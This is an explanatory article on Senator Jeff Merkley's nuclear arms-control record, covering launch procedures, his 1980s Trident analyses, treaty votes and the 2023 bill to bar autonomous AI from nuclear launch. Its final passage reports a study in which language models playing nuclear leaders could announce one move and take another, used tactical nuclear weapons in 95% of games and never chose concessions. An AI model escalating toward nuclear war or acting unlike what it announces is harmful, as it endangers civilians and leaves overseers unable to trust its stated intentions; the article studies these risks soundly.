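# Jeff Merkley's record on nuclear arms control and his support for keeping AI out of launch decisions

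## How a nuclear launch is decided, and Merkley's work as an analyst in the 1980s

Jeff Merkley, a Democrat, has represented Oregon in the US Senate since 2009 and co-chairs an informal group of legislators on nuclear arms control. In 2023 he cosponsored a bill by Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts to keep artificial intelligence (AI) from launching nuclear weapons. He had worked on the underlying problem in the 1980s, when he studied nuclear missiles for Congress. One of his papers dealt with the fear that new weapons would lead a government to fire in response to a warning alone.

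### From warning to launch

A US nuclear launch depends on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, networks, procedures and people that warn of an attack and carry a president's orders to nuclear forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes the "always/never" requirement that governs all of them. Crews must always be able to carry out a president's launch order, however badly the country has been damaged, and no weapon may ever go off by accident or without the president's authority. These requirements conflict because a system that reacts quickly leaves less time to catch mistakes.

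Satellites would give the first sign of an attack. Their infrared sensors pick up the heat of a missile's engines within minutes of liftoff, and ground radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and Britain then track the missile. Before telling the president that an attack is under way, the military looks for agreement between two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, usually infrared and radar. This guards against a fault in either one.

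If the warning holds up, officers connect the president by secure line to the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other advisers. The head of Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs US nuclear forces, explains the options. A military aide who stays close to the president carries the "football", a satchel of war plans, including a one-page list of the main choices. *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair, 2018) reports that notification often failed to reach key advisers in time during exercises and real missile scares, and that the president and the STRATCOM commander sometimes had only each other to talk to.

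Once the president chooses, the Pentagon's war room checks the president's identity against codes on a card known as the "biscuit". It then sends the firing crews an order shorter than a tweet, containing the war plan, the time to begin, a code to unlock the weapons and a second code to prove the order is genuine. At the Cold War missile site that the National Park Service now preserves, two officers would have verified the message and opened a small red safe holding two launch keys. The crews can check only whether the codes match. Blair points out that they assume the order came from the president, although the war room and its alternates hold the codes and the president does not.

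Most of the times in the table below come from Blair. The software column draws mainly on *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), which examines where AI is likely to enter these systems.

| Stage | Time | Where software could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Within minutes of liftoff | Telling warheads from decoys, filtering out false alarms |
| Assessment and calling the conference | Whatever the missile's flight time leaves | Merging sensor data and intelligence into one picture |
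| Briefing the president | As little as 30 seconds | Modelling threats, comparing responses |
| The president's decision | Six minutes or less | Advice, or in the extreme case the choice itself |
| Authentication | A few seconds | Checking codes |
| Sending the order | A couple of minutes | Routing messages around damaged or jammed links |
| Execution | Silo missiles away within five minutes of the president's order, submarine missiles in about 15; bombers need about eight hours to approach their targets | Updating target lists |

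A missile from the other side of the world takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine near the US coast takes about 15. Allowing five minutes to launch the silo missiles and six for the president to decide, that leaves about 19 minutes in the first case and four in the second to detect the attack, assess it and get everyone on the call.

Analysts disagree about how much of this time the president would have. The Congressional Research Service, in a separate paper on launch authority, reports estimates of less than ten minutes, and a brief from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, puts the maximum at twelve. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two or three minutes at best, after subtracting the time officers need to establish that the attack is real. Under any of these estimates, the president would not have time to examine the evidence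 personally.

Computers have been part of this chain since the late 1950s, when the air defence network SAGE linked warning systems to the centres that directed interceptors. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025) describes automation and AI as having been integral to nuclear operations for decades, but ambitions for the technology have grown. Saltini and colleagues report that in 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, called AI "central" to modernising NC3, while insisting that human judgment would remain the final authority. Correll, a later STRATCOM commander, likewise said that AI will not replace people in key decisions, according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*.

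Those assurances cover one row of the table. Software that filters the alarms and models the responses is decision support. It doesn't launch weapons, but it determines much of what a president with six minutes to decide will know. A rule that reserves the final choice for a person therefore doesn't limit how much the software shapes that choice.

### Sole authority and launch on warning

Only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, and nobody else has to consent, a power known as sole authority. The secretary of defense does not confirm the order. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs helps authenticate it and inform the president, but General Mark Milley, who held the post in 2021, told Congress that he was not in the chain of command for a launch. Officers may refuse an illegal order, but the Congressional Research Service expects legal doubts to lead to consultation and a revised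 order more often than to a refusal.

The president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike grew out of the first use of the bomb. Knight-Boyle (2025) shows in *All the King's Weapons* that the secretary of war and the army chief of staff approved the July 1945 directive to drop atomic bombs on Japan, and that President Harry Truman had little part in it. Truman took control of any further use that August. In 1948 the National Security Council adopted NSC-30, which left the decision to the president, and the Pentagon reaffirmed the rule in 2024. Knight-Boyle regards sole authority as largely a policy tradition with constitutional support, whereas the Congressional Research Service treats it as inherent in the president's role as commander in chief. The distinction matters to Congress, which can change a tradition far more easily than a constitutional power.

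The short deadlines come instead from launch on warning, the option of firing missiles when sensors report an incoming attack, before any warhead has landed. (Lewis and many others call it launch under attack, though some documents distinguish the two terms.) Missile silos sit at known, fixed places, so an enemy can aim at them, whereas submarines at sea can hide and wait. By 1968, an internal history from the US bomber and missile command suggested that firing on warning was the best military answer to Soviet submarine missiles aimed at the silos. The National Security Archive (2019), which publishes declassified records, has traced how the idea entered the official war plan under Presidents Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan. Launch on warning was therefore an established American option when Merkley began to write about the Soviet version.

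Formally, the president can always wait, but General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces whom Blair quotes, thought the system was in practice "structured to drive the president invariably toward a decision to launch under attack". Blair wanted to abolish both launch on warning and silo missiles because a false alarm could push a president into starting a nuclear war by mistake. Defenders of prompt launch answer that the president can choose to delay, that no adviser would read ambiguous data as an all-out attack, and that having both options strengthens deterrence. Blair concedes that even the worst false alarms of the Cold War never reached the president, which suggests that the screening of warnings worked. But he adds that presidents received word of ambiguous threats several times in the decade or so before he wrote, as missile launches around the world multiplied.

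### Merkley at the Pentagon and the Congressional Budget Office

Merkley earned a master's degree in public affairs at Princeton in 1982 and joined the Office of the Secretary of Defense as a Presidential Management Fellow, under a federal scheme that recruits people with new graduate degrees. He then moved to the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the non-partisan agency that analyses costs and policy choices for Congress. By July 1986 he was working in its National Security Division. He returned to Portland in 1991 to run a housing charity.

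Accounts of Merkley's Pentagon years differ slightly. In a statement that The Corvallis Advocate printed in full in *Sen. Merkley was a Pentagon Nuclear Weapons Analyst* (2026), he recalled working as a nuclear weapons policy analyst at both the Pentagon and the CBO. *Jeff Merkley for Senate (D-OR)*, a profile by the Council for Livable World, an advocacy group that supports him, describes his Pentagon work as concerning the security of American military technology and places the nuclear analysis at the CBO. The two descriptions may overlap. The CBO work is better documented because his name is on the studies.

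The House Budget Committee requested the first of them, *Trident II Missiles* (Merkley, 1986). The Reagan administration was asking Congress to begin buying the Trident II, a submarine-launched missile with a larger payload than the Trident I and nearly twice its accuracy. Merkley compared the administration's plan with three cheaper alternatives and analysed what the new missile could destroy.

The Trident II missile's main new capability was destroying hardened targets, such as missile silos and command bunkers encased in concrete and steel. Merkley rated a target's hardness by the blast pressure that would give it a 50% chance of major structural damage. Against a silo rated at 5,000 pounds per square inch, a Trident I warhead that arrived and detonated had about a 15% chance of destroying it. The heavier of the two warheads planned for the Trident II had about an 80% chance.

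Speed mattered as much as accuracy, because only ballistic missiles could hit Soviet silos before the missiles inside were launched, or reach command centres before leaders there could make and communicate decisions. Ballistic missile warheads arrive in 15 to 30 minutes, while bombers need several hours. Merkley counted 1,650 US missile warheads able to destroy hardened targets in 1986 and projected about 6,800 by 2000, some 4,800 of them on Trident IIs, which would cost $26 billion. The share of a notional set of 2,000 moderately hard targets that submarine missiles alone could destroy would rise from 28% to 85%. Leaving the first eight submarines with their old missiles would limit that share to 75% and save $5.3 billion, while cancelling the Trident II would limit it to 32% and save $9.6 billion.

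Supporters of the missile pointed out that Moscow had about three and a half times as many of these warheads as Washington. They argued that Soviet leaders valued their own political control and military power above all, so a threat to bunkers and silos would deter them better than a threat to cities. They also argued that it would make a limited Soviet strike less tempting, because if the United States could reply only by hitting cities, Moscow might expect it to hold back for fear of losing its own cities. Some supporters hoped that the Soviet Union would respond by putting its missiles on vehicles, which are hard to find and can therefore safely wait out an attack.

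Opponents thought deterrence was already strong. The United States could destroy the Soviet Union as a functioning society without hard-target warheads. Even a strike limited to American silos would kill at least 100,000 people at once and millions later through fallout, so no Soviet leader could count on a restrained response. Opponents also thought the new warheads would add danger, because Soviet commanders who feared for their silos might prepare to launch on warning, with fewer steps for double-checking the evidence and authorising a launch. That would raise the chance of an unauthorised launch or one based on wrong information. The Soviet Union might also build mobile missiles and still keep its vulnerable silos.

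### The arithmetic of a silo attack

Merkley's threshold for a hard-target warhead shows why the fear was reasonable. To qualify, a warhead needed at least a 70% chance of destroying a target of a given hardness, on the condition that it arrived and detonated. He chose 70% because two such warheads give better than a 90% chance. The target survives only if both fail:

1 − (0.3 × 0.3) = 0.91

Missiles also break down. Merkley assumed that 80% would work, which cuts each warhead's chance to 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. For two warheads the result is

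1 − (0.44 × 0.44) ≈ 0.81

Both calculations treat the failures as independent, which is reasonable if the warheads are on separate missiles. If they share a missile, one breakdown loses both, and the chance of destroying the silo drops to 0.8 × 0.91, or about 73%. The improvement over the older weapon is large either way. With separate missiles, two Trident I warheads would destroy a silo hardened to 5,000 pounds per square inch about 23% of the time, and two of the heavier Trident II warheads would destroy it about 87% of the time.

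The Soviet Union had about 1,400 silos. If each had an 81% chance of being destroyed, a government that waited for the warheads to land would keep about 270 missiles, while one that fired on warning would have launched all 1,400 before the silos were hit. Waiting would lose about four in five missiles if the warning was true, but firing would start the war if it was false. Better attacking warheads would destroy more missiles and so increase the pressure to fire early. Yet a commander who means to fire early has to finish every check within the warheads' flight time, and submarines close to the coast can halve that time. This leaves less time for assessment and deliberation, which depend on human judgment. The 1986 study's passage on launch on warning is about people deciding in a hurry and does not mention AI, but the same shortage of time makes faster software attractive.

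American silos were similarly vulnerable. Merkley calculated that about 16% of US Minuteman missiles would survive an attack by 2,000 warheads of the main Soviet type; the Defense Department expected 20% to 35%. The United States could wait with less risk because most of its submarines would survive, whereas silo missiles were the core of the Soviet force. The expected losses create pressure to fire early, but how far leaders would yield to it depends on what other weapons they have in reserve and how much they trust their sensors.

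### Missile tests and arms control, 1987

Merkley's next Trident paper, the Congressional Budget Office's *The Trident II Missile Test Program* (1987), addressed a narrower problem at the request of the senior minority-party member of the Senate Armed Services Committee. The Navy planned to test the missile with eight large warheads and with twelve smaller ones, while US and Soviet negotiators were trying to agree on how many warheads to count for each type of missile. Merkley examined three options. The United States could test both versions and insist on counting eight, which the Soviet Union would probably resist. It could test both and accept a count of twelve, which would mean either fewer submarines under a treaty limit or 400 to 900 "phantom" warheads that counted against the limit but did not exist. Or it could cancel the twelve-warhead tests, which would cause a few months' delay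 but strengthen its case for counting eight.

Both prefaces state that the CBO's mandate is to provide objective analysis and that the study makes no recommendations. The agency took responsibility for its answers to questions chosen by congressional committees or their members. Merkley was therefore reporting the opponents' argument about launch on warning, alongside the case for the missile, and neither paper is evidence of his own opinions.

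## Treaty votes, arms-race bills and the working group, 2009 to 2024

Merkley's votes and bills as a senator are better evidence of his own views. His first major nuclear vote came on 22 December 2010, when the Senate approved New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The roll call in the Congressional Record's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010) lists Merkley among the 71 senators in favour, with 26 against. A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, which meant 65 that day. New START would have failed without the 13 Republicans who, according to Brookings, a Washington think tank, defied their leaders to support it.

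Two Arizona Republicans, Jon Kyl and John McCain, led much of the opposition. According to BASIC (2010), a disarmament think tank, they thought the treaty restricted missile defence and doubted that Russia would comply with it. Roll Call's *Democrats could stymie nuclear arms race after US leaves pact* later recounted that President Barack Obama had agreed to rebuild much of the Cold War arsenal to win Republican votes. The resolution of approval therefore required him to certify that he intended to modernise or replace the bombers, submarines and land-based missiles. Senators voted on the treaty and this requirement together, so Merkley's vote shows that he wanted the limits but not what he thought of the new weapons.

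### Bills to limit first use

From 2017 Merkley supported Markey's bills to stop a president from using nuclear weapons first unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike. Markey introduced the first version in September 2016 with no cosponsors, according to LegiScan's *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2016* (2016). He reintroduced it in January 2017, and Merkley became the third of its 13 cosponsors on 13 March, according to GovInfo (2017). Merkley cosponsored the U.S. Senate's *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2019* (2019) from the first day, and BillTrack50 (2021) lists him as a sponsor of the 2021 version. He is listed directly after Markey in LegiScan's *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2023* (2023) and the U.S. Senate's *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* (2025). The versions from 2017 to 2023 all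 stalled in the Foreign Relations Committee, although Merkley was a member of it and Democrats controlled the Senate for the last two.

The 2017 and 2019 bills would have directly prohibited the president from using the armed forces for such a strike. Markey then switched to a funding ban, according to the summary in The Lobby News' *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2021* (2021). Under the Constitution, no money leaves the Treasury unless Congress has appropriated it, so Congress can restrain a president by forbidding any spending on an activity. This has a stronger legal basis than an order to the commander in chief, but it works best on slow and expensive projects. A nuclear launch takes minutes and uses missiles and crews that Congress has already paid for, so a funding ban could only make the order illegal and leave officers to refuse it.

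The 2019 bill also did not restrict launch on warning. It defined a first-use strike as one made "without the President determining that the enemy has first launched a nuclear strike". A president who believed a false alarm would have made that determination and could legally fire. Markey's bill would have restrained a president who chose to start a nuclear war, but it did not address the concern of the critics whose case Merkley had summarised in 1986, which was that commanders might start one by mistake.

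The argument for another bill, which Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts wrote and Merkley cosponsored in April 2021, deals more directly with mistakes. Its one operative sentence, in the U.S. Senate's *To establish the policy of the United States regarding the no-first-use* (2021), would make it US policy "to not use nuclear weapons first". Warren argued in her office's *Warren, Smith, Colleagues Introduce "No First Use" Bill for Nuclear Weapons* (2021) that threatening to go first raises the chance of a miscalculation or an accident. Opponents of the Trident II had said much the same about threatening Soviet silos. But the bill was a statement of policy with no penalty or funding ban to enforce it, and it could reassure an adversary only if the adversary believed it.

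### The Prevention of Arms Race Act

Merkley's main bill concerned the INF Treaty. The 1987 agreement banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Under it, the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles and inspected each other's compliance. Missiles based in or near Europe could arrive so quickly that each side might have had only minutes to respond to a suspected launch. In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the treaty with a new ground-launched cruise missile, the SSC-8. On 20 October 2018 President Donald Trump announced that the United States would withdraw from the treaty.

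Merkley introduced the Prevention of Arms Race Act on 28 November 2018 as S.3667. GovInfo (2018) lists six cosponsors, including Markey and Warren, and no action after the Senate referred the bill to the Foreign Relations Committee. He introduced a second version, S.312, on 31 January 2019, two days before the State Department's deadline for Russia to comply. It had 12 cosponsors, according to LegiScan's *Prevention of Arms Race Act of 2019* (2019), including most of the senators then seeking the Democratic presidential nomination. No Republican cosponsored either version, and S.312 also never left committee.

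Congress could do little to keep the United States in the treaty, so Merkley tried to block the missiles that would follow a withdrawal. The U.S. Senate's *Prevention of Arms Race Act of 2019* would have barred spending to buy, flight-test or deploy American ground-launched ballistic or cruise missiles in the treaty's range, including those with conventional warheads. It didn't cover research, or missiles carried by ships, submarines or aircraft.

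The ban would end once the secretary of defense, with the agreement of the secretary of state and the director of national intelligence, had briefed Congress and delivered a report. The 2018 bill set five conditions for this report and the 2019 bill seven. Most called for analysis that the Pentagon could do by itself:

- the threat to the United States and its allies if Russia deployed such missiles without limit
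- the programmes that would offset the Russian missiles, and their cost
- the missions against Russia and China that new American missiles would serve
- how far sea- and air-launched missiles, which the treaty allowed, could do the same job
- the damage to NATO unity and to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons

The other two conditions were much harder to meet. The report had to include a signed commitment from an ally in NATO or the Indo-Pacific to host the missiles and, for any deployment in Europe, the consent of NATO's governing council, which meant all 29 member countries. No ally had publicly offered, and Roll Call noted the long-standing opposition to American nuclear weapons in countries such as Germany. Even a test flight in the United States would have had to wait until a foreign government agreed to host the missiles.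 The secretary also had to confirm that the United States had not rejected any Russian offer to exhibit the SSC-8 or take a comparable step towards openness. Russia had made such an offer that month, so the secretary could not have confirmed this if Washington turned it down.

In *Merkley, Warren, Gillibrand, Markey, Senators Introduce Bill to Prevent Nuclear Arms Race* (2018), published by his office, Merkley called a new arms race "costly to our treasury and dangerous for the world". He had more success that week when the Foreign Relations Committee unanimously approved his nonbinding resolution supporting the NPT. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, cosponsored the resolution, which urged the administration to extend New START to 2026 and settle the INF dispute by diplomacy. The United States left the INF Treaty in August 2019 and tested a ground-launched cruise missile the same month.

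### The working group and its letters

By April 2021 Merkley was also co-chairing the Nuclear Weapons and Arms Control Working Group, which his office described as newly formed in *Merkley, Markey, Beyer, Garamendi Lead Congressional Push*. The group draws on both chambers, though people often call it a Senate group. Merkley and Markey lead it with Representatives Don Beyer of Virginia and John Garamendi of California, all Democrats. Garamendi's office counted 20 members in June 2021. As an informal body, the group cannot pass or amend bills or compel anyone to testify, and it works mainly through public letters.

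When the co-chairs extended the group into a new Congress in February 2023, they hoped to build bipartisan support, according to Representative Garamendi's office (2023). They had found little Republican support, and everyone who signed the six letters described here is a Democrat except Bernie Sanders, an independent who caucuses with them.

The Nuclear Weapons and Arms Control Working Group (2021) wrote to President Joe Biden on 20 April 2021, soon after he extended New START for five years. The signers wanted talks with Russia on another treaty, with deeper cuts and new limits on shorter-range weapons. They also sought understandings on missile defences, hypersonic weapons and "other new technologies" that might hinder efforts to reduce the risk of inadvertent nuclear war. The signers did not mention AI, though it would fit that phrase.

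Their next subject was the Nuclear Posture Review, in which each new administration sets out its nuclear policy. Their letter of 21 July 2021 opposed two weapons from Trump's 2018 review: the W76-2, a low-yield warhead already aboard submarines, and a nuclear-armed cruise missile that ships or submarines would launch (Senator Markey's office, 2021). The signers also asked for an independent study of whether the existing Minuteman III silo missiles could last until at least 2050, which would put off a replacement estimated to cost $264 billion over its lifetime. A follow-up letter in January 2022 called on Biden to declare that the United States would never use nuclear weapons first (Senator Markey's office, 2022). The Washington Examiner's *Congressional Democrats urge Biden to change US nuclear doctrine* reported 55 signers.

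Between those two letters, on 4 November 2021, the four co-chairs wrote to Biden about China (Senator Markey's office, 2021). They proposed an agreement not to attack or interfere with nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, because blinding an opponent's warning systems could look like the start of an all-out strike. They also warned that early-warning satellites may struggle to detect hypersonic gliders, which follow unusual paths, leaving leaders less time to decide in a crisis. Of all the letters, this one comes closest to addressing the problem of human judgment under time pressure.

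In their May 2023 letter about the Hiroshima summit of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, the co-chairs urged Biden to acknowledge the suffering of the atomic bombs' survivors, announce steps towards disarmament and repeat his invitation to Russia to negotiate (Senator Merkley's office, *Merkley, Markey, Garamendi, Beyer Urge President Biden to Propose Steps*, 2023). In a letter a year later, they and seven colleagues pressed him to try again for talks with Russia (Senator Markey's office, 2024). Russia had suspended its part in New START in February 2023 but promised to stay within the treaty's main limits.

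None of the six letters mentions AI or automation, including the one from May 2023, which came only days after Markey introduced the AI launch bill with Merkley's support. The letters express concern about accidents, miscalculation and short deadlines. Merkley co-wrote each of them with at least three other people.

### The deterrence case against these positions

Merkley's critics could point out that Russia had cheated on the INF Treaty for years. The treaty also did not bind China, which had deployed large numbers of the missiles the United States was barred from having. Staying in would therefore have restrained only the United States. Elbridge Colby, a former Pentagon official in the Trump administration, told Roll Call in 2019 that he worried hostility to Trump might lead Democrats to abandon the nuclear modernisation they had funded under Obama.

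"There is no doubt that Russia is violating the INF Treaty", Merkley said in his office's *Merkley, Senators Introduce Bill to Prevent Nuclear Arms Race* (2019), but he wanted to bring Russia back into compliance rather than free it to build more. Withdrawal would not remove Russia's missiles or China's. His argument was weakened by the failure of more than four years of American pressure, though his bill's findings put part of the blame on Washington for cancelling at least two rounds of talks with Russia in 2018. Critics of withdrawal also noted that the United States was years behind Russia in this class of missile. That made leaving the treaty look reckless, but a ban on testing would have prolonged the delay.

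The dispute over the W76-2 was about a supposed gap in deterrence. Russia has many low-yield weapons, and the 2018 review raised the concern that Moscow might use one in a regional war, expecting the United States to back down if it could answer only with far more destructive warheads. A small warhead on a submarine missile was meant to give a president a proportionate reply. Supporters of the Trident II, the missile that carries the W76-2, had made a similar argument in the 1980s about a Soviet attack on silos. Defense Daily reported that Senator Jim Inhofe and Representative Mike Rogers, the senior Republicans on the two armed services committees, urged Biden not to cut the warhead or the cruise missile.

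The working group thought that both weapons were more likely to "invite miscalculation in a crisis" than to strengthen deterrence. A country tracking an incoming Trident cannot tell whether it carries the small warhead or several large ones, and would have to guess within minutes. The group also considered conventional forces a more credible threat than first use, and feared that Russia and China would respond to any American advantage with new weapons.

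The July 2021 letter cited Obama's 2013 guidance that the United States could safely go up to a third below New START's limits whatever Russia did. But that guidance predated both the American finding that Russia had broken the INF Treaty and China's reported construction of some 250 new missile silos. The co-chairs called the silos a mounting concern. They proposed responding to China's expansion by negotiating while the American and Russian stockpiles were still several times larger, but acknowledged that Beijing had so far refused to talk.

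### What the group asked for and what happened

| Request | Outcome by the end of 2024 |
|---|---|
| Regular talks with Russia | Began after the June 2021 summit in Geneva; collapsed when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 |
| A successor to New START | None; Russia rejected an American offer of talks |
| A promise never to use nuclear weapons first | Biden declined to make one in his October 2022 review |
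| Retire the W76-2 | Biden kept it |
| Cancel the sea-launched cruise missile | Biden cancelled it in the same review; Congress kept funding it and in December 2023 ordered the Pentagon to develop it |
| Extend the Minuteman III instead of replacing it | The Pentagon went ahead with the new missile, Sentinel, after its estimated cost had passed $130 billion |
| Nuclear talks with China | Held in November 2023, for the first time in five years; Beijing suspended them in July 2024 |
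| Recognition of the survivors at Hiroshima | The G7 leaders visited the museum and met a survivor |

Even the successes are hard to credit to the letters. Biden had said as a candidate in 2019 that the United States did not need new nuclear weapons, so he probably needed little persuading about the cruise missile. Congress then overruled him in a defence bill that the working group had no power to amend.

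## The bill against launch by AI and what became law, 2023 to 2024

Three of the working group's four co-chairs were among the first sponsors of the *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023*. Markey introduced it in the Senate as S.1394 on 1 May 2023, with Warren, Merkley and Sanders as cosponsors. No Republican senator cosponsored it. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, had introduced the House companion, H.R. 2894, five days earlier with Beyer and Ken Buck, a Colorado Republican. The two bills differ only in small points of wording.

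Merkley cosponsored the bill, which shows that he supported its text, but he does not appear to have said anything in public about AI and nuclear launch. The published arguments for the bill come from others, mainly Markey, who said that only people should have the power to launch nuclear weapons, "not robots", as MeriTalk reported.

The bill stalled in the Senate Armed Services Committee. *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* (2023), an entry in the American Institute of Physics' bill tracker, lists the bill's introduction as the only action. Fox News reported that Markey also filed the ban as an amendment to the annual defence bill that July. The amendment did not become law.

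### What the bill would have banned

S.1394 opens with nine findings. Several concern the laws of war. They cite the rule against indiscriminate weapons, and an argument by Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic that robots lack the compassion and judgment to treat people humanely. Others cite American policy. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every step critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up, wanted the United States to seek similar commitments from Russia and China.

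The sponsors based their case on humanitarian law, existing policy and the consequences of a nuclear war. None of the findings mentions false alarms, the short time a president would have to decide, or launch on warning, which Merkley had written about in 1986.

The binding part is a funding ban. No federal money could go towards using an autonomous weapons system without meaningful human control to launch a nuclear weapon, or "to select or engage targets for the purposes of launching a nuclear weapon". How much this covers depends on two definitions:

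- An autonomous weapons system is one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The sponsors took this from a Pentagon directive and fixed it as the directive stood on the day of enactment, so the Pentagon could not have loosened the ban later by rewriting its own rules.
- Meaningful human control is human control of "the selection and engagement of targets" and also of "the time, location, and manner of use".

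Merkley's Prevention of Arms Race Act had expressly covered buying and testing missiles, but the ban in S.1394 applied only to using an automated launch system. The Pentagon could still have researched and built one, though officials would have struggled to get money for a system they could not lawfully use. A funding ban therefore works better against automation than against first use, because a new launch system needs years of appropriations.

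### Firing, targeting and warning

S.1394 would have forbidden letting software detect an attack and fire missiles by itself, even if a president had switched the system on beforehand, because the software would then determine when the missiles were launched.

The bill would probably have allowed software that picks targets for an officer to approve, even if the officer had only seconds to approve a list and no means of checking it. The ban mentions selecting targets, which seems to cover such software. But a system that must wait for approval cannot engage targets without further intervention, so it falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapons system. Even if the definition did cover it, the Pentagon could argue that approval amounts to human control.

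The ban leaves a large gap because it clearly does not cover software that only assesses a warning, which neither selects targets nor launches anything. Early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track missiles, according to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), and AI could improve how they process, verify and present the data. But if the software mistook something harmless for an attack and a president launched nuclear weapons in response, nobody would have broken this law. The 2022 policy went further because it covered actions critical to "informing" the president as well as those that carry out an order.

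S.1394 would also have left the president with sole authority to order a launch, even against all advice, because it required human control without specifying which humans or how many. Markey's bills on first use, which Merkley also supported, dealt with that authority separately.

### Objections to the ban

The bill's supporters agreed that the Pentagon already had a human-in-the-loop policy, which may make the bill look redundant. John Tierney, the director of Council for a Livable World, endorsed it as "codifying existing Department of Defense policy" and hoped it would reduce the risk of a launch by mistake. Markey's press release, which Framingham Source reprinted, presented the bill as protection against "any future change in policy". That is a good reason for a law, because each administration writes its own nuclear review and can drop its predecessor's promises, while repealing a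 law takes a vote of both chambers. Biden repeated the human-in-the-loop promise in a memorandum on AI and national security in October 2024, as Liang (2024) reported in *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*, but a successor could withdraw that too. However, S.1394 would have protected only part of the policy, because the ban did not cover how software informs the president.

The word "meaningful" is another difficulty, because the bill lists what a person must control but sets no standard for how well. It gives no minimum time for the decision and does not require the person to see the underlying data or to have a workable way of refusing. Checking a foreign country's compliance would be harder still. Inspectors can count missiles, but they cannot easily tell what a command system's software does, and an update could change it after they leave. Lin's (2025) five principles for using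 AI around nuclear weapons include meaningful human control, the difficulty of verifying international limits on AI, and the view that countries should manage the risks through limits they impose on themselves. S.1394 was a self-imposed limit of this kind. It did not depend on inspecting other countries, and Congress could have questioned American officials about how they applied it.

Some strategists reject the ban's premise. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argue in Air University's *America Needs a Dead Hand* that new weapons are shortening leaders' decision time so much that it may soon be impossible to detect an attack, decide on a response and send the order in time. They propose an automated system that would ensure retaliation. Critics of launch on warning also argue that leaders have too little time, but they draw the opposite conclusion.

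The United States has less need of such a system than a country with vulnerable forces, because its submarines could survive an attack. Horowitz (2026) similarly concludes that the more confident a nuclear-armed government is that it could retaliate after being hit, the less likely it is to adopt AI in dangerous ways. But submarines do not fully address the concerns of Lowther and McGiffin, who also fear that an attack would confuse commanders and damage their communications. Submarines are a weaker deterrent if launch orders might not reach them.

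Tougher communications and arrangements for surviving leaders to take over would address that problem without letting a machine fire. The Soviet Union partly solved it with Perimeter, also called Dead Hand. According to Schwartz and Horowitz in War on the Rocks, the system monitored for a nuclear attack and, if it could not reach the leadership, passed the authority to launch to a lower-level official. Because a person would still have fired the missiles, S.1394 might have allowed an American version. Schwartz and Horowitz also warn that a government could use automation for aggression, by seizing something and using an automated threat to deter anyone from taking it back. A threat that no leader can call off may be more believable, but also more dangerous if the machine is wrong.

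### Whether people overrule the machine

The most serious objection is that a person who relies on a machine's advice may approve whatever it recommends, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by AI. They were less likely to correct a mistake when doing so took extra effort or when they already thought well of AI. Checking a missile warning takes far more effort than fixing a label, and a president would have only minutes to do it.

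Military training may help. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) tested 236 West Point cadets in May 2025. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice, right or wrong, from a supposed AI system or human analyst, and could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

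The researchers measured automation bias in the easier rounds, in which people could check the AI's advice against the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of the trials counted, against 9% for the public. These figures understate the problem because they include trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of following it and the public had an 18.2% chance, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. Both groups rejected correct advice much more often, in about 45% of all the trials counted.

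These results suggest that human approval is not always a formality. They also show the opposite danger, that people ignore a machine when it is right. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after disregarding a combat system that had correctly identified the aircraft.

Yet the experiment differs greatly from a nuclear decision. The cadets could verify the answer by looking, whereas a president depends on sensors and on the officers who interpret them. The researchers credit West Point's training for the difference in results but could not prove that it was the cause, and AI changed rapidly in the three years between the two surveys. The president, who makes the final nuclear decision, is an elected politician who may have had no such training. The researchers also could not test whether people fail to act when a system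 gives no alert.

The quality of the advice also matters. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games, and 76% reached threats of a strategic nuclear strike. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions.

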